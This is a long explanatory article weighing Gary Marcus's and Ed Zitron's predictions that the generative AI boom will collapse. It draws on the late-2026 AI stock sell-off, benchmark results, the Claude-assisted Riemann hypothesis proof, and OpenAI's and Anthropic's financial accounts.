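# Gary Marcus, Ed Zitron and the forecast that generative AI will collapse

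## Who the skeptics are and what they mean by a collapse

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Its best-known products are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, technology companies have spent heavily on chips and data centers to run such products. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) cites estimates as high as $800 billion a year. Many investors and economists doubt that revenue will ever cover the cost. Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron go further and forecast that the boom will collapse. Marcus bases his argument mainly on the technology's limitations, and Zitron mainly on its cost.

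Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who spent the first 25 years of his career as a cognitive scientist. In 2014 he co-founded a machine-learning startup, Geometric Intelligence. Uber bought it in 2016, and Marcus left soon afterwards. His criticism of AI began long before ChatGPT (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘It’s almost tragic’*). In a 2012 *New Yorker* article he compared deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, to a ladder that would not reach the moon. In *Rebooting AI* (2019) he described a "gullibility gap", people's readiness to credit machines with intelligence they lack, and in 2022 he argued that deep learning was hitting a wall. He began warning about AI's finances in 2023. Marcus favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, so he objects to one way of building AI rather than to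 AI as a whole.

Zitron runs a small public relations firm, EZPR, writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. In a *Wired* profile excerpted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026), Tommy Craggs reported that the newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers and described Zitron as the person other media call when they want someone to talk about the bubble. The newsletter is long and often abusive about technology executives. Nick Heer, a technology blogger whom Tsai also quotes, finds two themes in it, that AI makes no economic sense and that it has little use. Heer thinks the public deserves a more sober and accurate critic.

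Marcus and Zitron have an ally in finance, Jim Chanos, who is famous for betting against the energy company Enron before its bankruptcy in 2001. Chanos is a short seller, which means he borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, so unlike a columnist he loses money when he is wrong.

### Where the money goes

The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Building a model is called training, and running the finished model to answer users is called inference, which is a separate expense. A lab can therefore earn more from a customer's subscription than it spends on inference for that customer and still lose money overall because of training and research. The comparison of revenue and inference costs per customer is called unit economics. Labs have improved their models in large part by scaling,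 which means using more computing power, more data and larger models. Scaling is why the industry buys so many chips, above all from Nvidia.

AI labs that lose money need outside funding. Shareholders provide some of it and lenders provide more. Suppliers also contribute. When Nvidia funds a company that then buys Nvidia chips, the arrangement is called circular financing, and it can make demand look stronger than it is.

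A bubble is a period in which prices and investment exceed what later earnings can justify, so anyone who calls one early is making a forecast. Marcus told Lichtenberg in August 2025 that nearly 500 private AI companies had a combined valuation of $2.7 trillion. He guessed from one month of OpenAI's sales that the whole sector's revenue was $25 billion a year, which would put the valuation at more than 100 times revenue. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI alone was taking in about $50 billion at an annual rate, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Valuations had also grown a great deal by then.

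### Four different events

"Collapse" in this debate can mean a fall in share prices, the failure of a company, a cut in AI investment, or a halt in technical progress. Each of these can make the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

When share prices fall, shareholders lose money, but the company's bank balance doesn't change, because investors trade existing shares with one another. A low share price hurts a company that has to raise more money, as most AI labs do, though the damage can take months or years to appear.

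If a company fails, its customers, engineers and data centers remain, and rivals can take them over. This is especially likely if the company had no technical moat, meaning an advantage that competitors cannot soon copy, because its customers will move to another chatbot and somebody will still have to buy chips to serve them. The exception would be a failure large enough to drag down suppliers and lenders. OpenAI is the obvious candidate. Oracle, which has a contract to provide it with computing power, announced unprompted in November 2026 that it had all the funding the contract required.

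A cut in investment would slow scaling, which requires buying chips. But existing models would still work, and researchers could still look for better methods on the hardware they had. The economic historian Carlota Perez, whose work Lichtenberg summarizes, found that technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century went through frenzied investment and a crash but left behind something durable, such as railways.

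Conversely, a halt in technical progress wouldn't necessarily bring down share prices. They could stay high for years as long as buyers expected progress to resume. Marcus recognizes this. He told Lichtenberg that he thinks every day about a line usually credited to Keynes, that markets can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent.

### What each man predicts

Marcus predicts that valuations will fall, and he believes scaling has limits that no amount of spending will overcome. But he has said that generative AI will not disappear, and he told Lichtenberg that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was not a bad model. His complaint was that people had been led to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In his account, investors paid high prices because they thought scaling would lead to AGI, and prices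 will drop when enough of them stop believing that.

In *Two ways it might all fall apart*, a newsletter post of August 24, Marcus (2026) named unpaid bills as another route to the same end, one he had given less attention. He still expected "the whole thing to collapse, sooner or later", perhaps suddenly and perhaps as a slow fizzle. It is hard to see how that forecast could turn out wrong, because it has no date, "the whole thing" could mean any of the four events, and Marcus gives no threshold for a fizzle. He wrote the post on a morning when technology shares were down. Nvidia's shares reached their all-time high six weeks later, on October 6, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

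Zitron's central forecast is that OpenAI will run out of money and bring down other companies with it. He expects this bankruptcy to cause the cut in investment. His argument does not depend on technical progress stopping, but he has repeatedly said that it already had. Dan Luu, a programmer whom Tsai quotes at length, checked Zitron's record. He found that Zitron wrote in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu points out that both statements were false when Zitron made them. In mid-2026, Zitron conceded that there had been limited improvement.

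Luu also found that when someone asked Zitron for the date by which the bubble would pop, he answered "No later than Q2 2026". That quarter ended on June 30 without a collapse in share prices, and OpenAI was still in business. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, went on to set a record in October, according to the Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026).

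### The sell-off of October to December 2026

Share prices did eventually fall. Nvidia's had been falling for five weeks when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after revelations about his private life raised questions of national security. Technology shares sank that day and then quickly recovered, according to AFP's *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026). The worst came the following week. By the close on Friday, November 20, Bomey reports, Nvidia was 47.5% below its October 6 level and had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, was down 17.9%, and the S&P 500 was down 11.6%. Traders call a fall of more than 10% from a recent high a correction, and a fall of 20% a bear market.

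Huang's exit was one of several things that made the fall worse. The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) attributes investors' worries to the heavy borrowing behind AI investment, the uncertain returns on it, and the political scrutiny likely to follow the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Voters had also backed moratoriums on data centers, and high interest rates were making it more expensive to borrow for the build-out. Marcus and Zitron have pressed the worries about borrowing and returns for years, but the others are not theirs. Nobody can say precisely how much each factor contributed to the fall.

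In that same week, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of nearly $116 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier, but its shares still fell 2.9%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's revenue doubled to $116 billion and shares still fell 2.9%* (2026). The company also raised its revenue outlook for 2027.

Anthropic, which was making heavy losses, went public that same week, while investors were selling off AI shares. On November 19 it raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering in history, and trading opened at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price fell during the day and closed just over $97, 17% above the offer price.

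Outlets disagree about what that made Anthropic worth. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives the most useful figure, $1.3 trillion at the first day's closing price. Euronews's $2 trillion uses the opening price, which did not hold through the day. The difference between the two prices is too small to explain the whole gap, so the outlets must also have counted shares differently. Dividing each valuation by its price gives about 13 billion shares for Bhuiyan's figure and 18 billion for Euronews's. Landymore's $1.5 trillion fits the $83 offer price and the larger count.

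Nvidia reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23, after President Trump intervened with the board, and its shares rose 31.5% that day. They had fallen 47.5% since October, so the rally recovered roughly a third of the loss and left them about 31% below where they began. Huang's return didn't account for the whole gain, since futures trading pointed to a rise before the news broke. The next day both Nvidia and Anthropic ended sharply lower, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026).

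After that the two companies' share prices diverged. Anthropic touched $73.85 in the week of Huang's return, well under its offer price, but by November 30 it had closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports a record intraday high of $123.18 on December 3. Nvidia gained 2.7% on December 1 and lost 7.81% on December 4.

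The indexes partly recovered and then stalled. At the end of November, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). They then rose briefly, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The percentages below are calculated from Bomey's figures for November 20.

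| Close | S&P 500 | Below October 6 | Nasdaq Composite | Below October 6 | Source of closing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 20 | 6,910 | 12% | 22,618 | 18% | The Straits Times |
| November 23 | 7,237 | 7% | 24,090 | 13% | The Straits Times |
| November 27 | 7,298 | 7% | 24,130 | 12% | Reuters |
| December 1 | 7,404 | 5% | 24,800 | 10% | Xinhua |
| December 4 | 7,297 | 7% | 24,187 | 12% | Xinhua |

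AI stocks fell on December 4 because of two pieces of news. Nvidia was likely to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and OpenAI's revenue had barely moved in two months, leaving it nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in a single Tokyo session, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), and Oracle's fell to their lowest price in more than three years. This gives Zitron some support, because his forecast depends on trouble at OpenAI spreading to its backers and suppliers, and investors evidently think it would.

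So far the trouble has been limited to share prices, so the episode meets only one of the four senses of collapse. Even in that sense the evidence is mixed, because Nvidia's fall was severe but neither the S&P 500 nor the Nasdaq reached a bear market. Marcus has declared that the bubble has popped, but he can be right only if falling share prices are enough to count as a collapse.

OpenAI and Anthropic are still operating, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. Nvidia's revenue, which comes largely from other companies' spending on AI, had doubled. Analysts at Barclays wrote on the day of Huang's return that the risks should make the build-out "slower and more selective rather than derail it". But quarterly revenue reflects orders placed before the worst of the sell-off, and companies could still cut spending in 2027. Gary Gensler, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission,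 expects a cut because, in his reading of history, heavy investment in a new technology levels off and then falls.

Technical work went on throughout. On December 1, with the Nasdaq a tenth below its October level, Nvidia and Amazon both unveiled new models.

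## Marcus's argument from the limits of language models

The case that Marcus has built up in his newsletter has four premises and a conclusion:

1. LLMs have no world model, so scaling cannot make them reliable.
2. Without reliability, profitable uses are few.
3. Every company follows the same recipe, so none has a technical moat, and price wars follow.
4. Valuations assume that AGI is near.

Therefore prices must fall.

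Marcus has two independent arguments that profits will be low. The first is that language models lack world models, which makes them unreliable, and "without reliability, profits are limited", as he put it in a post forecasting that generative AI would fall apart in 2026. The second is that competition limits profits, since even a perfectly reliable chatbot would earn little if five companies sold the same one. The premise about AGI explains why investors pay so much anyway.

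### World models and reliability

Marcus uses "world model" to mean an internal representation of the things in a situation and of what can happen to them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a man and a goat can cross a river in a boat that holds them both. The correct answer is that they cross together in one trip. But a model trained on many versions of the famous puzzle about a goat, a wolf, a cabbage and a boat that is too small may reply with a series of trips and a warning about a wolf that isn't in the question. This is a hallucination, a falsehood that the model presents as fact. In *Not on the Best Path*, Hoffmann asked Marcus about mistakes of this kind, and Marcus answered that the models don't really have a representation of what a man or a boat is.

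He traces the problem to an experiment he described in 1998. He trained a small neural network to return whatever number it was given, using only even numbers written in binary. It handled some even numbers it had never seen but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the training had taught the network nothing about a final 1. Marcus concluded that such networks can fill gaps between their training examples but are bad at going beyond them. On this view, more data widens the range of cases a model can handle, but the model still fails outside that range.

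Models now do well on at least some tests designed to take them outside their training data. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model must work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quotes, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of levels. It is hard to see how a system could do that by reproducing familiar patterns. Still, each level has a definite solution, and a model that can solve them may still invent legal citations.

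In 2014 Marcus proposed a different test, in which an AI would watch a film, build a picture of what is going on, and explain why the characters acted as they did or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that he would be impressed by a system that could do this with new films.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The recent result that is hardest to reconcile with Marcus's argument is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the count of primes can stray from a standard estimate (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Their proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic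 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it had little bearing on AGI. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have found the proof alone. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that people had spent years building. Medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which relied on brute force and led to little else.

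Alpöge did steer the search, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. AI also needs much less help with lesser problems. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a comparison in *Quanta Magazine* between this proof and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof, but Torres also lists an article in which two number theorists discuss what the proof's new ideas could lead to.

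Marcus's argument about checking is stronger. In mathematics a computer can reject every false step, so a model can be wrong thousands of times and still reach a correct answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading safety advocate, starts from much the same observation and reaches the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. So a lot depends on how much valuable work can be tested. Computer code largely can be, but a contract negotiation can't, at least until the other side has signed.

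### Scaling, algorithms and symbolic tools

Marcus's broader answer to the evidence of progress is that scaling did not produce it. He made this argument on a podcast with Jim Chanos in September 2026, which Long Yue (龙玥) reports in Chinese in *“AI空头”思考*. He said that pure scaling had stopped improving the systems by about 2024. They now improve through code interpreters, which let a model run a program instead of guessing the result, and harnesses, the conventional software that directs a model and checks its output. Both borrow from the symbolic tradition in AI that Marcus has long defended. He thinks the companies won't admit this because it would undermine the story that spending more money on bigger models solves everything.

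Lean fits this account well, since it is a symbolic tool and the Riemann proof depended on it. But Lean and mathlib existed before Claude could use them to prove anything so hard, so something else must have changed as well, perhaps the way models are trained. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and it reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time when Marcus thinks scaling ran out. The change roughly coincided with the rise of "reasoning" models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Reinforcement learning may use a symbolic checker to decide what to reward, but it changes the neural network. The pace has not slowed since, at least in work related to AI research, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues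 (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR.

There is also evidence that the underlying networks are still getting better, even without tools. Pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, teaches it to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. Researchers measure this loss before any reinforcement learning, and neither a harness nor a code interpreter affects it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the loss falling over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

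Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees with Marcus on an important point. He writes that better algorithms have driven the growth in capabilities in recent years more than additional computing power has. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, and outsiders' guesses have usually been too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who also attributes much of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing power. This should worry anyone who invested on the theory that models improve mainly because companies buy more chips. Kaplan has an interest in praising his own company's algorithms, but his claim also weakens one of the industry's main arguments for spending.

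It supports only part of Marcus's argument. An algorithm in Kaplan's sense need not be symbolic, since better ways of training neural networks also count. And if models improve quickly without a matching increase in computing power, the limits of scaling are less of an obstacle to progress than Marcus supposed. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that algorithmic progress and compute are hard to separate because many innovations help large models much more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A company without enough chips for the larger run would not find out how useful the technique was.

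### Whether unreliable AI can pay

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried to find out whether models can do the jobs of Epoch AI's own staff. They gave models tasks that people at Epoch do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

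The next round, in November, supports Marcus. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful a model will be at work. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so an employer can't rely on them to catch their own mistakes.

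But two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, and customers will also pay for work that falls short of an employee's if it is cheap and they can spot the errors. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, the August 2023 essay that began his financial warnings, Marcus predicted that programmers would stay happy with generative AI because they have the training to find its mistakes. He thought that coding and routine copywriting could never support the valuations of the time. Revenue for the whole field was then rumored to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's revenue alone is now $50 billion a year, which is at least 50 times as much and exceeds the $29 billion valuation that Marcus doubted the company could live up to.

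So generative AI has many uses, judging by sales, though they may be concentrated. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. They built their benchmark around fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law.

In November Marcus answered that studies keep finding a poor return on companies' AI spending. He also pointed to what he calls the Klarna effect, in which companies boast about AI and later rehire people. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) allows that the models may be improving but says they may not improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. This is more defensible than his first premise, that scaling cannot make them reliable, and it can be tested by measuring how fast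 the models improve. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points between reports published three weeks apart. A few more rounds would show whether that was a fluke.

### Moats and falling prices

Marcus's third premise, that companies using similar techniques on similar data would end up with similar products, has held up best. He argued this in 2023, and on the podcast he said that no company now keeps a lead for more than two weeks. In *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, Ma (2026) summarizes an article in which Marcus compared AI companies to airlines, which earn thin margins, face intense competition and high costs, and depend on other companies' hardware. Ma adds that Microsoft was considering a cheaper model from China's DeepSeek for one of its AI agents.

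DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Ma reports that by June 2026, security researchers thought another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, could match American models at finding security bugs, though Anthropic and OpenAI were still ahead on other tasks. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, Marcus (2026) says Chinese open-weight models forced the price wars he had predicted.

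Prices have fallen. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks drops by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The decline is steepest just after a score is first reached, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% after two years. One explanation Roodman and Bye offer is that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors and better technology bring the price down. An open-weight model that reaches the same level a quarter later arrives after the price has already fallen by about two-thirds.

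This is what a price war looks like, and it helps Marcus. But the same figures count against his claim that inference is too expensive to leave much room for profit, because a lab that needs less computing power to answer a question can lower its price and keep its margin. Tabarrok (2026) applies this point to open models in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, arguing that they are less of a threat than they appear because the leading closed models are getting cheaper too. Anthropic, for instance, launched Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a word or part of one), considerably less than Fable 5.1. Customers can pay double to have it run 2.5 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

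Profits depend on whether the labs' costs are falling as fast as their prices, which Epoch's estimate doesn't show. Nils H. Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that prices are low partly because investors subsidize users. Another reader, Mira, pointed out that the cost of finished work includes retries, checks and a human to approve the result, and expected it to fall much more slowly. Labs also have to pay for training. Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop, and cheaper inference won't recover that if competitors sell something as good a few months later.

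Suppose, though, that Marcus is right and AI becomes something like the airline business. Airlines go bankrupt fairly often and their investors do badly, yet the planes keep flying. His third premise is a good reason to expect lower share prices and perhaps some company failures, but no reason to expect people to use less AI.

### Whether investors are paying for AGI

In his 2023 essay Marcus said that the fundamental error was to treat generative AI as equivalent to AGI. On the podcast he said that OpenAI's valuation rests on a promise of AGI that the company doesn't know how to keep. He compared OpenAI with WeWork, the office-rental company that SoftBank backed at a valuation of tens of billions of dollars before its plan to go public failed.

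Investors could be paying high prices simply because sales have grown very quickly. Marcus's post on the Riemann hypothesis contains some evidence for this. He noted that the news had barely moved Anthropic's shares in after-hours trading, and he thought this showed that investors understood how narrow the result was. But if they were paying mainly for the prospect of AGI, solving the most famous problem in mathematics should have excited them. He approvingly quoted Sebastien Krier of Google DeepMind as saying that solving an old problem in pure mathematics does nothing immediate for Anthropic's operating margins. Investors who care about operating margins have less to lose from disappointment about AGI. The share price doesn't prove much, however, because this was a single weekend of thin trading during a sell-off.

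Marcus also makes an argument that doesn't rely on the premise. In *Game over, man?*, he argues that Anthropic's finances don't justify its valuation once its liabilities are included (Marcus, 2026). This claim is about Anthropic's accounts and doesn't depend on whether AGI is near. It is close to Zitron's position.

### How his forecasts turned out

The four premises don't establish when prices will fall, but Marcus has often tried to predict it. He made his boldest attempt in August 2024, when he wrote in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* that he had just sent *Wired* an essay predicting a collapse in 2025 and already regretted it, because the collapse was "days or weeks" away. The table scores his main forecasts against events up to December 4, 2026.

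| Date | Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Generative AI might be a financial "dud" | Revenue grew at least 50-fold, but lasting profits have not appeared | Wrong on revenue, open on profits |
| August 2023 | OpenAI would lose its lead | Anthropic's best model roughly ties with OpenAI's on Epoch's index and beat it on Epoch's work tasks | Right |
| August 2023 | No technical moat, and price wars | Cheaper Chinese open-weight models compete with American ones, and prices fall about 13-fold a year | Right |
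| August 2024 | Collapse likely before the end of the year | The boom went on for two more years | Wrong |
| September 2025 | "Peak bubble", about Oracle's deal with OpenAI | Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% by November 16, 2026, but Nvidia's peaked in October 2026 | Right on Oracle, wrong on the market |
| After September 2025 | 2026 would probably be the year it all fell apart | AI shares fell sharply, but OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in business and progress continued | Right on share prices only |
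| November 16, 2026 | "Game over" for the current bubble | Anthropic went public three days later and closed above its offer price, and the indexes regained part of their losses | Too early to score |

Marcus understood the industry's competitive structure earlier than most people, and he deserves some credit for the Oracle call, since he was writing about Oracle at the time and didn't pick it out afterwards. But his timing has been poor, and anyone who sold AI shares on his August 2024 warning missed two years of rising prices. He also claims a good record on technology. In December 2022 he made seven predictions about the limits of GPT-4, among them that it would hallucinate and make stupid errors. He says that essentially all of them came true, for GPT-4 and for every LLM since, though it was fairly safe to predict that a model would still make some stupid errors.

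In his post of November 13, 2026, Marcus acknowledged that inflated valuations "persisted a *lot* longer than I expected". He says the economics never made sense, but it was hard to guess when everyone else would notice, as with the cartoon coyote who runs off a cliff and doesn't fall until he looks down. That may be true, but it means his argument gives no basis for predicting when a collapse would come.

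## Zitron's argument from OpenAI's accounts

Zitron's forecast is easier to test than Marcus's because it depends on whether OpenAI can pay its bills, and companies keep records of what they earn and owe.

Zitron argues that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he said of these companies, "I don't think a single one of them is profitable in inference." He added that the cost of inference wasn't falling and that low prices were subsidies that would have to end. On this view, doubling the number of customers would double the loss, so OpenAI must keep raising money and will fail when investors refuse. By then, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, will have built data centers relying on OpenAI's promises, and Nvidia will depend on their orders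 for chips. They will all lose money when OpenAI stops paying.

The second half of this argument could be right even if the first half is wrong, because a company can make money on every subscription and still sign contracts it can't honor.

### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

In June 2026 Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which a source had leaked to him and which the *Financial Times* verified. The numbers in the table come from his *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, except for the last two rows, which are calculated from the others.

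| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $2.37 | $1.60 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |

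Zitron led with OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge rather than money spent. Before OpenAI restructured in late 2025, its investors held rights that could convert into ownership, and American accounting rules treat such rights as a debt. As OpenAI's valuation rose, the debt grew on paper, and OpenAI had to record the increase as a loss. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes the *Financial Times*' source as putting this charge at roughly $30 billion and saying it shouldn't recur.

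Without the charge, OpenAI lost about $8 billion, roughly 60% more than in 2024. Revenue grew much faster, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.38 to $0.61.

The $8 billion figure, however, understates OpenAI's losses. It is what remains after the accounts assign $21.8 billion of the year's total loss to other owners, an adjustment that Zitron said he couldn't explain. The operating loss is calculated before that adjustment and is a better guide to the business. It more than doubled, to $20.9 billion. Pixel Envy's post describes it as shrinking, which is true only relative to revenue.

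### What it costs to serve a customer

These losses all include the cost of research and of training new models, so they don't show whether OpenAI loses money on its customers. The relevant figure is cost of revenue, which is what a company spends to deliver its product. OpenAI's was $7.5 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion, so it kept 43 cents of each dollar after these costs, up from 28 cents in 2024.

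Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* argues that this refutes the most important part of Zitron's argument. A company that loses money on its typical customer gets closer to bankruptcy as it grows, but one that makes money on its typical customer can pay for even very large fixed costs if it grows enough. The article's author is critical of the industry and has written a book about how to stop it.

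The accounts might understate the cost of serving customers in two ways. First, OpenAI could count some of the expense of its free users as marketing. But even if its entire sales and marketing budget had gone to running free chats, which it surely didn't, OpenAI would have roughly broken even on serving all its users.

The other comes from an earlier leak. Zitron told Bateman that OpenAI had spent $12.4 billion on inference between January 2024 and September 2025. That is more than its cost of revenue for all of 2024 and 2025, $10.15 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI must book some inference elsewhere, perhaps under research, since researchers also have to run models. In *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, Zitron estimated that OpenAI took in about $8 billion in the first nine months of 2025, which with 2024's revenue makes $11.7 billion. In the worst case for OpenAI,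 where all $12.4 billion went on serving customers, it spent about $1.06 on inference for each dollar of revenue.

Zitron had told Bateman that inference cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue. He based this on a revenue estimate of only $2.27 billion for the first half of 2025, which he calculated from the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. The technology publication *The Information* had reported $4.3 billion for the same period, which fits the audited total for the year far better. As late as April 2026, Zitron thought it very unlikely that OpenAI had made $13 billion in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had overstated revenue slightly by promising "well more" than $13 billion.

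According to Obsolete, Zitron replied that training costs should count towards the margin. Obsolete calls this moving the goalposts, which is fair, because Zitron had told Bateman that OpenAI was losing money "just on the inference". But training costs are a good reason to doubt the business, because a lab has to keep paying them to keep up with its competitors. One of Obsolete's readers, who has worked in startups for more than a decade, objected that the article also ignored the cost of winning customers. In 2025 OpenAI spent slightly more on sales and marketing than it had left from its revenue after paying to serve its users. It would still have lost $1.7 billion if it had done no research.

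The 43% margin is also an average. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee and keeps an agent running all day may well cost OpenAI more than they pay, so Zitron is probably right about some customers. He was wrong about the typical customer and about growth making things worse. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's revenue rose 3.5-fold, while its cost of revenue rose 2.8-fold.

### Anthropic's prospectus

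Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus that a company must file with American regulators before a public offering, has a headline loss much like OpenAI's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest that any company has recorded in six months. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million.

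Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year and recorded a net loss of $104 billion, again mostly because the value of its financing changed. These figures are from an amended filing, according to the CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). The operating loss was $1.26 billion, and operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

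The S-1 reports total spending on computing, including training, but doesn't list the cost of serving customers separately. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on computing and had $2.55 billion in revenue, or $1.72 spent for every dollar of revenue. A year later it spent $18.8 billion and had $33.2 billion in revenue, or 57 cents for every dollar. The computing total includes inference, so in 2026 Anthropic spent less on the computing behind its answers than customers paid for them.

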